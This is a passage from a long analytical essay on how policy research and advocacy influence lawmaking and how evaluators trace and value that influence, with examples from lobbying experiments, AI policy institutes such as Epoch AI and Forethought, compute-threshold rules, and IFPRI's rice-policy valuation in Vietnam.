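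Advocates have also let researchers randomise their campaigns. In New Hampshire, a coalition that wanted smoke-free workplaces used software to direct its supporters' emails to some legislators and not others. The experiment included 120 legislators, according to *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a guide from the education campaign group 50CAN. In *Ask the expert* (2023), Daniel Bergan, who ran the experiment, estimates that the emails raised support in critical votes by 20 percentage points.

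Bergan and Richard Cole then ran a similar experiment with 148 Michigan legislators and an anti-bullying bill. Legislators in the treated groups were due to get 22, 33 or 65 calls from constituents. The calls raised support by about 12 points, but 65 calls worked no better than 22. The effect didn't depend on a legislator's party or how competitive the district was (Bergan, 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*).

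Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested the effect of expert information instead of calls from voters. They ran four trials with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In the first, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed members in person on bills to help veterans, while a legislative staffer gave other members the same information. In the second and third, a college's lobbyist asked nearly every legislator to tweet support for education funding, but sent a page of research only to some. In the fourth, the president of a trade association emailed half the legislators about student aid.

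| Who gave the information | How legislators could show support | Support without it | Support with it | Adjusted effect in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' advocate, 2016 | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 (−5.3 to 2.9) |
| Legislative staffer, 2016 | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 (−2.1 to 10.1) |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Tweeting | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 (−4.1 to 1.3) |
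| College lobbyist, 2017 | Tweeting | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 (−4.2 to 2.4) |
| Trade association president, 2018 | Tweeting | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The intervals for the advocate and the college lobbyist rule out effects as large as Bergan's, but not an effect of one point. Tweets are a weak test because hardly any legislators tweeted, with or without the research. The veterans trial is a better test because cosponsoring a bill is a more serious commitment than tweeting, and the advocate met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him.

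Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than lobbyists. Their own trial is weak evidence for this, because two popular bills happened to fall mostly in the staffer's group. Adjusting for that reduces the staffer's estimated effect from 10 points to 4, which could be due to chance. An earlier experiment in the same legislature is better evidence for their conclusion. Adam Zelizer said in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* that he briefed about 75 legislators on behalf of a caucus, each on four bills picked at random from 16. Camp and colleagues report that his briefings increased cosponsorship by about five points.

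Voters' calls may work better than a lobbyist's briefing because they show a legislator what people in the district want. Voters can also cite research when they contact officials. In a later study, Bergan and two colleagues asked local elected officials to rate the writer of an email about the minimum wage. Officials thought less of writers who disagreed with them, but were more likely to think a writer understood the issue if the email cited a study. Research can therefore help advocates even when it doesn't persuade anyone by itself.

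These results give some support to Green-Lowe's argument for hiring more advocates, though they support hiring people to organise voters more than hiring people to brief legislators' staff. Camp and colleagues add that their lobbyists arrived after the bills were largely finished. Lobbying might have more effect while a bill is still being drafted.

### What carries over to AI policy

At least one experiment was about AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained expert information about AI policy, some told a story, and the rest only described the organisation. Expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%, and Schiff and Schiff consider the two equally effective. If 50 offices in 1,000 would have engaged anyway,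 a 28% increase means 14 more. Engagement meant clicking on a link or signing up for a webinar, which is much weaker evidence of influence than a vote for a law.

The lesson from American cities is probably the most useful for AI policy. States already have unemployment offices that pay benefits, and American law extends those benefits when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A researcher who proposes another trigger, based on job losses in particular occupations, is changing an existing formula, whereas a tax on computing power would need new definitions, forms and inspectors. The 67% and 12% are adoption rates for letters, and the rates for laws are surely much lower, but the trigger should still have a better chance than the tax. A researcher could also find out early which office would run a new scheme and who would have to make it a priority.

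The effect sizes apply less well to AI policy. A Brazilian mayor can send reminder letters without asking a legislature and stop if they don't work, whereas a national tax on AI needs a majority and is hard to reverse. Researchers also had several trials of reminder letters to show the mayors, but nobody has tried taxing an economy in which AI does most of the work.

The 12-percentage-point effect Bergan found could matter in a close vote. Suppose a bill has 45 votes out of 100 and needs 51. If calls make each of the other 55 legislators 12 percentage points more likely to support it, the bill gains between six and seven votes on average, just enough to pass. A bill that starts with 30 votes would gain about eight and still fail.

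But anti-bullying drew little attention in Michigan, so even 22 calls may have surprised legislators. Legislators now hear about AI from voters, companies and two well-funded campaign networks. If the first few calls have most of the effect, as the Michigan result suggests, AI advocates may be too late to make them. Their opponents can also organise calls, and none of these experiments measured what happens when both sides do.

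Donating money also helps people get meetings with policymakers. In another experiment, an organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings, sometimes describing the attendees as donors. The Scholars Strategy Network (2016) reports that these supposed donors easily got extra access, though none had a famous name or had made a huge gift. Executives of an AI company can presumably get at least as much access.

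Frightening messages about AI could also backfire by making people less likely to act, even if the messages persuade them. 50CAN describes experiments in which a climate campaign emailed 101,451 people. Adding a paragraph about threats to food supplies or personal health moved opinion towards the campaign's position, but reduced petition signatures by 15% and 13% respectively. A group that warns voters about mass unemployment should test whether the warning makes them more likely to call a legislator.

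A decisive experiment on national AI rules is close to impossible because there are too few governments. Even a trial that briefed 25 American states and left the other 25 alone would reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise in adoption from 10% to about 45%. It would probably miss a rise to 20%, although a good law in two or three more states might justify the cost many times over. AI could also make the original proposal obsolete before researchers could measure adoption. Hjort and colleagues checked for it after one to two years, and DellaVigna and colleagues after two to six.

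### Slower routes

In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed that the American government auction radio frequencies instead of giving them away. One of the regulators asked him whether it was a joke. Over the following decades, economists made auctions an option that officials could take seriously, and the government held its first such auction in 1994. That kind of influence can matter more than winning one vote, but a two-year follow-up like the one in Brazil would have found no effect from Coase's paper.

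Examples like this are easy to choose with hindsight, because nobody keeps a list of the proposals that waited 35 years and were never adopted. But the American city trials offer some evidence of indirect influence that is more systematic. For 22% of the trials, staff said the city had later used similar messages elsewhere or run further trials. This was more common when the original result was statistically significant, and no more common when the letter already existed. Strong evidence may therefore have changed how officials worked even where the city dropped the message it had tested. The finding relies on what staff chose to mention, so DellaVigna and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

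Training future officials is another slow route, but researchers can test its early effects. The World Bank's *What happens when you train senior civil servants in econometrics?* describes an experiment with Pakistani officials training to be deputy ministers. Some received a book on how to tell cause from coincidence in data, and others received a self-help book. All of them had to summarise their book and explain how they would use it. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Mehmood, 2022) reports that the first group later scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in national exams on research methods and public policy, and said they valued quantitative evidence much more.

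Better exam results don't guarantee better policy, but these officials may be making decisions for decades. The same team has since randomly assigned senior Pakistani officials to AI training (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen 2024, *AI Education as State Capacity*). A fellowship that places AI researchers in government could run a similar experiment. If it had 60 good applicants for 30 places, it could draw lots and compare the two groups' careers ten years later. This would show whether the fellowship leads more people to work in government, but not whether they make better laws.

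Relationships with people already in office may help too. *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a trial in which some of 96 congressional offices received help from a programme that connects them with researchers. Those offices later said they found research more valuable for understanding issues than the others did. Such connections could matter when a new problem arises and a staffer needs to know whom to call.

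A crisis can make a neglected proposal urgent within weeks. In 2007, Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, proposed an agency to protect borrowers from dangerous loans. The financial crisis came the next year, and Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010. Warren's proposal gave reformers something specific to demand, but it was only one of several causes. She also campaigned for the agency, and the crisis made voters angry with banks.

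Crises also show which proposals a government can carry out. In March 2020, American lawmakers considered replacing the wages of workers who lost their jobs in the pandemic. Many states' old computer systems couldn't quickly calculate a different supplement for each person, so Congress gave everyone on unemployment benefits an extra $600 a week. Many low-paid workers then received more than they had earned. A plan for sudden job losses from AI could fail for the same reason, so those preparing one should check what state computers can do.

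The value of these slow routes depends on when AI transforms the economy. If it happens within ten years, an idea that takes as long as Coase's to influence policy will come far too late, and most of today's students will still be in junior jobs. A draft law for emergency income support, already tested on the systems that would make the payments, could be useful in the first month of a crisis. Someone would have to keep the draft up to date until then, which is dull work and unlikely to lead to a publication for a researcher.

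## How the impact of a research organisation is traced

Evaluators cannot measure an institute's overall impact with a randomised trial, so they collect documents, interview the people involved in a decision and try to rule out other explanations. They can often show that officials used a piece of research, but rarely that the officials would have decided differently without it. The same is true for AI institutes. Epoch AI, for example, has good evidence that other analysts rely on its data, but much weaker evidence that the data has changed a government's decisions.

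### Counting publications and readers

Most think tanks start by counting what they produce and who sees it. Bressan and Hoxtell (2023), in *Whose Bright Idea Was That?*, asked staff at 16 think tanks how they measured their influence. These ranged from the Brookings Institution in Washington to Grupo FARO in Ecuador. The study left out think tanks run by governments or closely tied to universities or political parties.

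Bressan and Hoxtell sort the hundreds of possible indicators into four types. Organisational indicators describe the institute itself, for example by how many funders it has. Activity indicators include the number of publications and workshops, and whether the institute's ideas appear in policy documents. Reputational indicators include citations and requests for advice, and reach indicators include website visits and social media followers.

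Most of the 16 think tanks tracked mainly or only their inputs and outputs. Their staff had little confidence that these numbers reflected influence, and none had a system they found useful in every respect. Only one think tank had ever hired outsiders to evaluate it, and only once. A sample of 16 is too small to show how common these weaknesses are, but think tank staff have little reason to exaggerate them.

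Counts of downloads and mentions can show that people had a chance to see the research, and a sudden fall in downloads is a useful warning. But counts are easy to inflate, for example by splitting one report into five posts, and hard to compare if the definition changes. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* lists more than 200 notable mentions in media and reports. Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026) lists 107 and describes this as twice the 2024 number. Epoch presumably became stricter about what counts as notable, but a donor who compared only the two totals would think that mentions had halved.

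Some think tanks judge the effect of their work as well as counting it. Staff at one that works on violent conflict record each publication or meeting and rate whether it changed what the intended audience knew, thought or did. Because staff rate their own work, the ratings are probably generous. However, each team also writes down its objectives at the start of the year, which makes it harder to claim later that a lucky result was planned.

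### Following the steps

A theory of change gives an evaluator something more specific to check. In the earlier example of a paper on unemployment insurance, she would look for evidence that an official read the paper, put its formula into a draft bill and persuaded legislators to pass the bill. If the official read the paper but the draft contains a different formula, the second step failed, and the foundation knows where to look for the reason.

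Even a complete chain doesn't rule out other causes, such as the trade union's campaign in that example. An institute can also write its theory afterwards to fit what happened, or make it so vague ("inform the debate") that almost any result fits.

Contribution analysis, which the Canadian evaluator John Mayne developed, starts with the theory of change and a list of everything else that could explain the result. The evaluator gathers evidence on all of it and writes a first account of what the research contributed, then finds the weakest part of that account, collects more evidence on it and revises. If the union had campaigned for a flat extension for everybody, its campaign might explain why the law passed but not why the law contains the economist's formula.

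The method is easy to abuse by listing only weak alternatives. Its standard is also low, since ten institutes could each truthfully say they contributed to the same law. A donor who funded all ten and added up their claims would count that law ten times.

The largest test of these methods on policy research was the Think Tank Initiative. Governments and foundations spent more than £100 million on it between 2009 and 2019, at first supporting 52 think tanks in Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Evaluating Capacity-Strengthening Impact* (Taylor, 2022) describes how the funders evaluated it. Taylor managed the programme in its second half, so he knows it well but isn't neutral.

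For its first five years, the initiative's only theory of change was a brief paragraph in the original proposal. Evaluators found that the funders they interviewed defined success differently. Some wanted better evidence to reach policymakers in particular countries, others wanted a measurable "step change" in how think tanks performed, and still others wanted each think tank to become financially secure. A think tank could therefore have succeeded by one standard and failed by another. The evaluators wrote a fuller theory of change and collected 65 "stories of change" from people involved in the projects.

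The funders also discussed comparing the think tanks they supported with rejected applicants, but decided this was unrealistic. A rejected think tank would have had little reason to open its files to them. Still, it's a pity that nobody tried a small comparison with the applicants that had just missed selection, because it would have given some idea of how the funded think tanks would have done without the money.

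In the second phase, the consultancy NIRAS used contribution analysis over almost four years, focusing on 13 of the think tanks. For each, it considered the initiative's money, training and contacts alongside other influences, such as the local labour market, other donors and how open the political system was. A few think tanks had been transformed and a few had only survived a turbulent period, but most were in between. The evaluators concluded that think tanks had used the flexible funding very well, and that technical support may not have achieved all that the funders expected.

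The evaluators did not try to find out whether the programme had improved people's lives, because the funders had ruled that question out early on as impractical. After ten years and £100 million, the evaluation therefore produced a good deal of evidence about organisations and some about policy, but none about impact in the strict sense. Some think tank leaders had worried that published judgements would damage their reputations and funding, which is a reason to treat what they told evaluators with some caution.

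A Scottish evaluation covered a similar period but a much narrower subject. In *How can a research program influence public policy?* (2025), Jensen, Noles and colleagues reviewed a decade of work by Scotland's Centre of Expertise for Waters, which arranges research on water for the Scottish government and its agencies. They interviewed 18 people who ran, advised or worked with the centre, surveyed researchers and users, interviewed six outside partners and then held two workshops to check their findings.

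The survey went to people from 60 projects, and 84 people from 34 of those projects replied. Of these people, 55% said their project had had an impact, 18% said it hadn't and 26% weren't sure. At least one person reported an impact for 23 of the 34 projects (68%). If none of the 26 projects without a reply had any impact, the rate would be 23 out of 60 (38%).

Twenty-five people said that their project had affected government policy, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check such answers against actual policy changes. The centre also commissioned the evaluation and employed one of its authors. Some answers would be easy to check. At one workshop, for example, a regulator said that officials were reviewing the subject of a report and would use it to decide how to regulate in future. An evaluator could compare that statement with the later rules.

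The evaluation is more useful on how research gets used. Public agencies can propose the centre's projects, and officials sit on the steering groups. Participants thought that projects worked best when everyone agreed at the start on what the research would produce, and when the steering group included people senior enough to act on the findings. Epoch's 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025 also answered questions that somebody had already asked. By contrast, macrostrategy researchers usually choose their own questions and then have to find readers.

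### Testing one explanation against another

In process tracing, an evaluator compares two explanations of a decision, such as "the research changed it" and "officials had already made up their minds", by looking for evidence that fits one much better than the other. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests for such explanations, which differ in what passing or failing them proves.

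Bayes' rule shows how much each test should change an evaluator's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the research mattered ÷ chance of it if the research didn't matter)

The table below starts from a 20% chance that the research mattered, or odds of one to four. All the probabilities are invented to show how the tests differ.

| Test | Example of evidence | Chance of finding it if the research mattered, and if it didn't | New probability if found | New probability if not found |
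|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The final document cites the paper | 60%, 40% | 27% | 14% |
| Hoop | An official had the paper before the decision | 95%, 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | A draft shows a number changed because of the paper | 30%, 1% | 88% | 15% |
| Doubly decisive | Full minutes show what decided the matter | 95%, 2% | 92% | 1% |

A citation is weak evidence of influence because officials often add one to support a choice they have already made. A marked-up draft is much stronger evidence, but not finding one means little, since most drafts never become public. The hoop test mainly helps to rule out claims of influence. If nobody in the ministry had the paper until after the decision, the paper almost certainly didn't affect it, unless its ideas had arrived by another route.

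An institute can cheat by looking only for evidence in its favour or by choosing generous probabilities. It can also count the same evidence twice. If an official praises a paper in an interview and again in a letter of support, the letter adds almost no new evidence.

### Britain's impact case studies

British universities have a strong financial reason to trace their influence. The Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of their research, helps determine how the government distributes about £2 billion a year. In the 2021 round, impact outside universities made up 25% of the result, and universities submitted nearly 6,800 case studies to demonstrate it.

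A case study is a short document that describes the research, explains what changed because of it and lists evidence, such as official reports or letters from people who used the work. The research had to date from 2000 or later and the impact from August 2013 or later. Panels of academics and people from outside universities graded each case on the impact's reach (how many people or places it affected) and significance (how much difference it made to them). The research only had to make a "distinct and material" contribution, so a university didn't need to prove that its research was the main cause.

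These rules suit slow research, because a paper from 2001 could still earn credit in 2021. They also require a university to name evidence that the assessors can check. But a department with 30 researchers had to submit only three cases and chose its best, so all three could be excellent even if the other 27 researchers had influenced nobody. Researchers also ask for the letters of support themselves and sometimes suggest the wording, so a letter is much weaker evidence than an unprompted remark in an interview.

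Independent institutes such as GovAI and Forethought don't take part in the assessment. A donor could still ask them for case studies in this format, and the most useful addition would be a few cases that the donor picks.

### What Epoch AI and Forethought claim

The impact reports of AI institutes mix different kinds of claim. The table sorts the main claims from Epoch's reports and Forethought's donation page by kind. Reach comes between outputs and outcomes because someone may see a paper without acting on it.

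| Claim | Kind | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch: more than 100 publications in 2025 | Output | Anyone can check |
| Epoch: 987,000 website users in 2025 | Reach | Its own statistics |
| Epoch: briefings for members of Congress and British officials | Reach | Its own account |
| Epoch: Coefficient Giving uses its estimates to forecast AI progress | Outcome | A named manager at Coefficient |
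| Epoch: a report on German computing strategy relied on its data | Outcome | A named policy specialist |
| Epoch: "direct impact on government policies" in 2023 | Claimed outcome | Consultations, a mention and written evidence |
| Forethought: more than 20 papers in its first year | Output | Anyone can check |
| Forethought: 140,000 YouTube views of one interview | Reach | Public count |
| Forethought: 80,000 Hours changed its ranking of problems | Outcome | Forethought's account of what the charity told it |
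| Forethought: a venture capital fund exists because of its research | Claimed outcome | Its own account |
| Forethought: its research fed into AI companies' plans | Claimed outcome | Advice to unnamed staff |

None of these claims is about impact in the strict sense of a change in people's lives, which isn't surprising for such new institutes. The claimed outcomes that involve other analysts are fairly convincing.

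The summary of Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* mostly covers staff, money and aims. The institute then had nine full-time-equivalent staff and a grant of $1.96 million. By 2025 it was spending $5 million a year. The number of reports and papers it published fell from 20 to 14 that year, while it published ten times as many newsletters and nearly three times as many short data analyses. Whether this was an improvement depends on who used the shorter pieces, which publication counts don't measure.

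Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* makes its boldest claim in the opening summary, which credits the institute with a direct impact on government policies. The evidence later in the report is more modest. Epoch advised a British ministry and the European Commission's research centre, the ministry discussed Epoch's work in a paper on the risks of advanced AI, and Epoch sent evidence to a House of Lords inquiry. These examples show that Epoch had access to policymakers, but they don't identify a policy it affected.

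Epoch's later testimonials are better because they describe particular uses. Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving wrote that Coefficient often used numbers from Epoch's reports in its forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, which matter to its grantmaking. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote that the company was using a method developed with Epoch to understand its own unreleased models. Both have ties to Epoch, since Coefficient is a major donor and Google DeepMind paid for the work on that method. But paying for research and then using it does at least show that an organisation finds it valuable.

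Forethought says at the top of a page that its research "helped to catalyze" the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, an investment firm that Geoff Ralston founded. This is a claim of contribution. Further down the same page, it says the research "led to the creation" of the fund, which is close to a claim of attribution. Ralston could settle the matter by saying when he first thought of the fund, what he had read by then and whether he would have started it without the research.

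Forethought's research probably influenced the charity 80,000 Hours' new ranking of the most pressing problems, which places extreme concentration of power second. According to Forethought, the charity named the research as one of the main influences on the ranking. The charity also links to the research extensively. However, Will MacAskill of Forethought co-founded 80,000 Hours, so the two groups might have influenced each other through conversation even if Forethought had published nothing. Tracing the impact further would mean asking people who changed careers whether the new ranking affected their choice.

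Funders have assessed these institutes from outside, as Longview and Coefficient did before recommending Forethought to donors. But funders mainly judge whether to give more money. To trace impact, an evaluator would need to interview the supposed users of the research, including some whom the institute hadn't suggested.

### From a trend in computing power to a federal rule

Epoch's data on the computing power used to train AI models is a good test case because American officials wrote rules based on that quantity. The first major finding came from *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, where Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated that the computing power used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since around 2010. The paper was published in February 2022, two months before Epoch existed, so Epoch's donors can't take credit for it, but they did pay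 for the much larger database that followed.

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). Epoch's data passes the hoop test because it had been public for well over a year by then. It was also relevant to the threshold, which was roughly five times Epoch's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, one of the largest models of the time. Officials who wanted a rule that covered only the next generation of models would have needed an estimate like this.

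But they could have got one from the companies, and many other people were proposing thresholds. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) notes that scholars and AI laboratories had supported the idea in recent years. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper led by Markus Anderljung of GovAI, gave 10²⁶ operations as an example of a possible threshold. The order used the same number more than three months later, so GovAI has a stronger claim than Epoch to have influenced it.

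The number alone doesn't settle GovAI's claim either. The paper had authors from several organisations, including AI companies, and two groups could easily have independently chosen the same round power of ten just above the largest existing models. The explanations also overlap, since Epoch's data could have reached the White House through GovAI's work. Anderljung told Epoch in 2025 that he cites few organisations more often. An interview with the people who drafted the order could establish which numbers they considered and who suggested them. An early draft with a different threshold, and a note explaining the change, would be close to conclusive evidence of where the final number came from.

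Epoch AI says its data has been cited by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that controls sensitive exports. A citation shows that somebody at the bureau found the data useful, but its significance depends on the claim it supports. If the bureau cited the data in a rule only to support a remark that models are growing quickly, the rule would probably have been the same without it, but if officials used the data to work out how many companies the rule would cover, it might have affected the rule's scope. The official who added the citation could say what would have changed if Epoch's figure had been half as large.

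The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote two rules that such data could have influenced. The first, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), proposed that companies report every quarter on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau took that threshold from the executive order, so it can't have come from anything the bureau read in 2024. Epoch might still have influenced later updates to the threshold, which the order required as technology advanced.

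Epoch had also studied a more unusual part of the order, a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as proteins. It found one model above that threshold and noted that the order was unclear about models trained on a mixture of data. The bureau's proposal left biological models to a separate survey. If that survey had defined mixed data as Epoch suggested, the match would have been much better evidence of Epoch's influence than a match on a round number that many people had mentioned.

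The second rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which restricted exports of advanced chips and of the trained parameters of some powerful models. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a summary in the AGORA database of AI laws, describes the rule's threshold for models as adjustable. An agency that has to keep adjusting a threshold needs regular data on new models, which Epoch collects. It is therefore plausible that Epoch contributed to the rule, but the bureau could also have relied on companies or its own engineers. Drafts of the rule would show whether the threshold became adjustable before or after officials looked at Epoch's data.

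Even if a research organisation could prove that it influenced these rules, that influence would have had little effect on companies. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting rule. Companies were due to start complying with the export rule on 15 May 2025, but the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The order's one concrete result was a mandatory survey of AI developers, which the bureau sent out in January 2024.

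The threshold has outlasted the federal rules. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI passed in 2025, also uses 10²⁶ operations to define the models it covers. An evaluator who stopped tracing when the federal rules ended would miss this. Crediting Epoch with the California law, however, would add another uncertain step to a causal chain that already had several. Epoch probably helped people think about thresholds in terms of actual numbers, but it would take interviews or drafts to show that any government chose a different threshold because of Epoch.

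### What the records leave out

Institutes usually write up their successes. Epoch's 2025 report prints ten favourable replies to its survey of users, but readers can't tell what share of all replies these were. Jensen and colleagues did better by reporting how many people had seen no impact or weren't sure.

A donor could reduce this bias by choosing the cases at random. For example, an evaluator could pick 20 of Epoch's 107 notable mentions and trace each one. If two had affected a decision, the true share among all 107 would probably be between about 1% and 32%. That range is wide but more informative than the two best stories alone. If each case took one person a week, the work would cost less than $100,000, or about 2% of what Epoch spent in 2025. An institute could also name five decisions it hopes to influence in the coming year and later report on all five.

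Some influence has to stay private. Forethought advises staff at AI companies on the risks it studies, and they may speak freely only because nobody will publish what they say. The think tank that rates its own activities has the same problem with confidential meetings. An evaluator could interview these people privately and publish only an overall judgement. It would help to ask what influenced a decision before mentioning the institute, because most people will politely agree that a named paper was useful.

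Claims of private influence are also easy to invent. One person told Bressan and Hoxtell that some researchers claim credit because they happened to be in the room when a policymaker took a decision. A more cautious think tank had organised a debate with an unpopular candidate who went on to win a local election, but it accepted that it couldn't take full credit for the result.

Delay makes impact harder to trace. Officials change jobs and forget where they first heard an idea, and most institutes start looking for evidence only when a funder asks. They could save a lot of work by keeping a dated record of who asked for a paper, who received a draft and what those people said they would do with it. Keeping the record takes almost no time or money, and ten years later it might be the only evidence that allows a claim of influence to pass a hoop test.

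Influence can also do harm, and none of the usual indicators would reveal it. A mistaken estimate cited by fifty governments looks like a success in an impact report. The danger is greater when many people depend on one source. Coefficient uses Epoch's figures in its forecasts, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, planned to use Epoch's index of AI capabilities in its own model. If the two forecasts agreed, a reader might treat them as independent, although an error by Epoch could have affected both.

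Careful research can also mislead. In 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and reported that the experts it had interviewed expected AI to need several years to solve the hardest ones. By September 2026, models had reached 94% on the benchmark, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A government that had planned around the experts' forecast would have expected more time. Epoch kept publishing scores, which showed that the forecast was too cautious, so readers could correct the mistake. An evaluator should check whether the people who used the original forecast saw the later scores.

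## How the value of research is put into numbers

Funders have to decide whether to pay for a paper years before an evaluator can trace its influence on a law. One approach is to estimate what the research is likely to be worth and compare that with its cost. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are guesses. Economists have tried this most seriously with food policy research. Their results are impressive, but most of the cases were chosen because they looked like successes. The big funders of AI safety mostly compare grants with one another and fund work in the hope of a few large successes.

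### The formula and an invented example

The expected benefit of one organisation's research on a policy is

chance × years gained × yearly benefit × share of the credit

The chance is the probability that all the research on the question, by every organisation, brings a better policy into force sooner. The years gained are how much sooner the policy takes effect. The yearly benefit is how much better off people are for each year of the policy, minus the cost of running it. The share is the part of the credit that belongs to the organisation asking for money.

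Suppose an institute wants $3 million to study benefits for people who lose their jobs to AI. All the numbers here are invented. The research on this question has a 2% chance of bringing a better scheme forward by one year, the scheme is worth $5 billion a year, and the institute deserves 10% of the credit:

0.02 × 1 × $5 billion × 0.10 = $10 million

Suppose a $3 million grant has a 2% chance of producing a $500 million benefit. The expected benefit is $10 million, more than three times the cost. If the chance is only 0.5%, the expected benefit is $2.5 million, which is less than the cost. The break-even point is 0.6%, and nobody can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance in advance.

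The funder also has to specify what the 2% measures. If it is the chance that this institute's own paper changes the decision, it already accounts for everyone else's work. Taking 10% of the result would then discount for that work twice, and the correct value would be $100 million.

Evidence can most easily narrow the estimate of the yearly benefit. A trial can measure how much a scheme helps people, and government records show what it costs. To estimate the years gained, a funder could ask officials when they would expect to act without the research, and check whether another institute is about to publish similar work. Methods such as contribution analysis and process tracing can use interviews and drafts to show that an organisation mattered, but they don't produce a percentage for its contribution.

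The chance that research will change policy is the hardest part to estimate. The natural method is to count how often similar research changed policy in the past, which requires a list of failures as well as successes. *A Reflection on Impact and Influence of CGIAR Policy-Oriented Research* (Renkow, 2018) describes two databases of policy changes linked to CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres. They list 94 changes between 2006 and 2014. There is no matching list of research that didn't change policy, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the 94.

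Better evidence on one input may not settle the decision. Suppose the chance is between 0.2% and 2%, and the yearly benefit is between $2 billion and $8 billion. With one year gained and a 10% share, the research is worth $0.4 million to $16 million. A good trial might narrow the yearly benefit to between $4 billion and $6 billion, which would make the research worth $0.8 million to $12 million. The $3 million cost would still be well inside that range.

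### Rice exports in Vietnam

The best precedent comes from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a CGIAR centre in Washington. In 1995 Vietnam limited rice exports with a quota and restricted the rice trade within the country. Officials worried that relaxing these controls would raise prices and leave poor people short of food. The Asian Development Bank paid for a study in which IFPRI surveyed more than 3,000 farmers, traders, millers and state companies, and built a model of Vietnam's food markets. Its results suggested the country could export more rice without endangering the poor. Exports rose from about 2 million tonnes in 1995 to 3.6 million in 1997, the year the government also liberalised domestic trade.

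IFPRI then hired an outside economist, James Ryan, to estimate the value of its research. Ryan (1999), in *Assessing the Impact of Rice Policy Changes in Viet Nam*, reports that 14 interviewees thought the policy changes had come earlier because of the research, and none disagreed. Only a few would say how much earlier, with answers ranging from six months to more than two years. He used one year as a conservative estimate and two years as an optimistic one.

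Ryan ran a version of IFPRI's model with the actual policies and again with the same policies delayed. A one-year delay would have cost Vietnam $16 million in 1996 and $35 million in 1997, or about $45 million in 1995 values. The research cost less than $1 million, so the ratio of benefit to cost was 56 to 1. The benefit of avoiding a two-year delay was $91 million, a ratio of 114 to 1.

This method gives IFPRI all the credit for the time saved and none for the benefits that would have come later anyway, which avoids having to choose a percentage for its share. The reforms were worth $222 million up to 2000, and IFPRI's part comes to between 20% and 41% of that. But some of the credit for the time saved may belong to the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank, which were also influencing the government. The government had also been opening up the economy for years.

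Ryan acknowledged other weaknesses. IFPRI had apparently picked the project because it looked like a success. He also valued the advice with essentially the same model that had produced it, so an error in the model could have made both the advice and its value look better than they were. An earlier version had given benefits more than twice as large. The reforms weren't secure either, as the government curbed exports again in mid-1998 and cut that year's quota from 4 million tonnes to 3.6 million.

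His conservative estimate of one year is also twice the shortest answer he was given. But even if the research saved only three months and the model overstated the benefits by a factor of two, the return would still be roughly 7 to 1.

A total in dollars may not show who gained and who lost. State companies lost profits they had made from the quota, while rice farmers got better prices. Ryan estimated that the reforms left 46,000 to 81,000 more people below the poverty line in each year from 1996 to 2000, at most about 0.1% of the population, though he thought growth might help the poor in the long run. A funder that cares mainly about poverty would value this research much less than one that cares about national income.

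### Adding up the successes

IFPRI's other early valuations covered its work in Bangladesh. According to Renkow, one valued the benefits of research that led to changes in food policy at $27–166 million. Another valued the benefits of research behind a programme that gave food to families with children in school at $248 million. The first study also covered that programme, so adding the two figures could count some benefits twice.

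The CGIAR Science Council's *Impact Assessment of Policy-Oriented Research in the CGIAR* (2008) puts the total of the three IFPRI valuations at about $200 million. Renkow's figures add up to at least $320 million, so the council presumably used lower estimates for some of them. CGIAR had spent about $800 million on policy research by 2004. The council then paid for seven more case studies, five of which produced dollar values. These five raised the total to $950 million, but CGIAR's spending had passed that amount by then.

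These totals compare the benefits of eight projects with the cost of all CGIAR's policy research. If the eight estimates are right, those projects nearly covered the whole cost, and the rest of the research needed to add only a small benefit to break even. But the centres proposed their own cases, and their own staff did nearly all the new studies. A random sample of projects would have given a much better estimate of the average return.

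Most research had no valuation. Raitzer and Ryan (2008) reviewed earlier assessments in *State of the Art in Impact Assessment of Policy-Oriented International Agricultural Research*. Renkow reports that 10 of the 21 assessments they covered showed only that the research had influenced somebody.

### Sharing the credit

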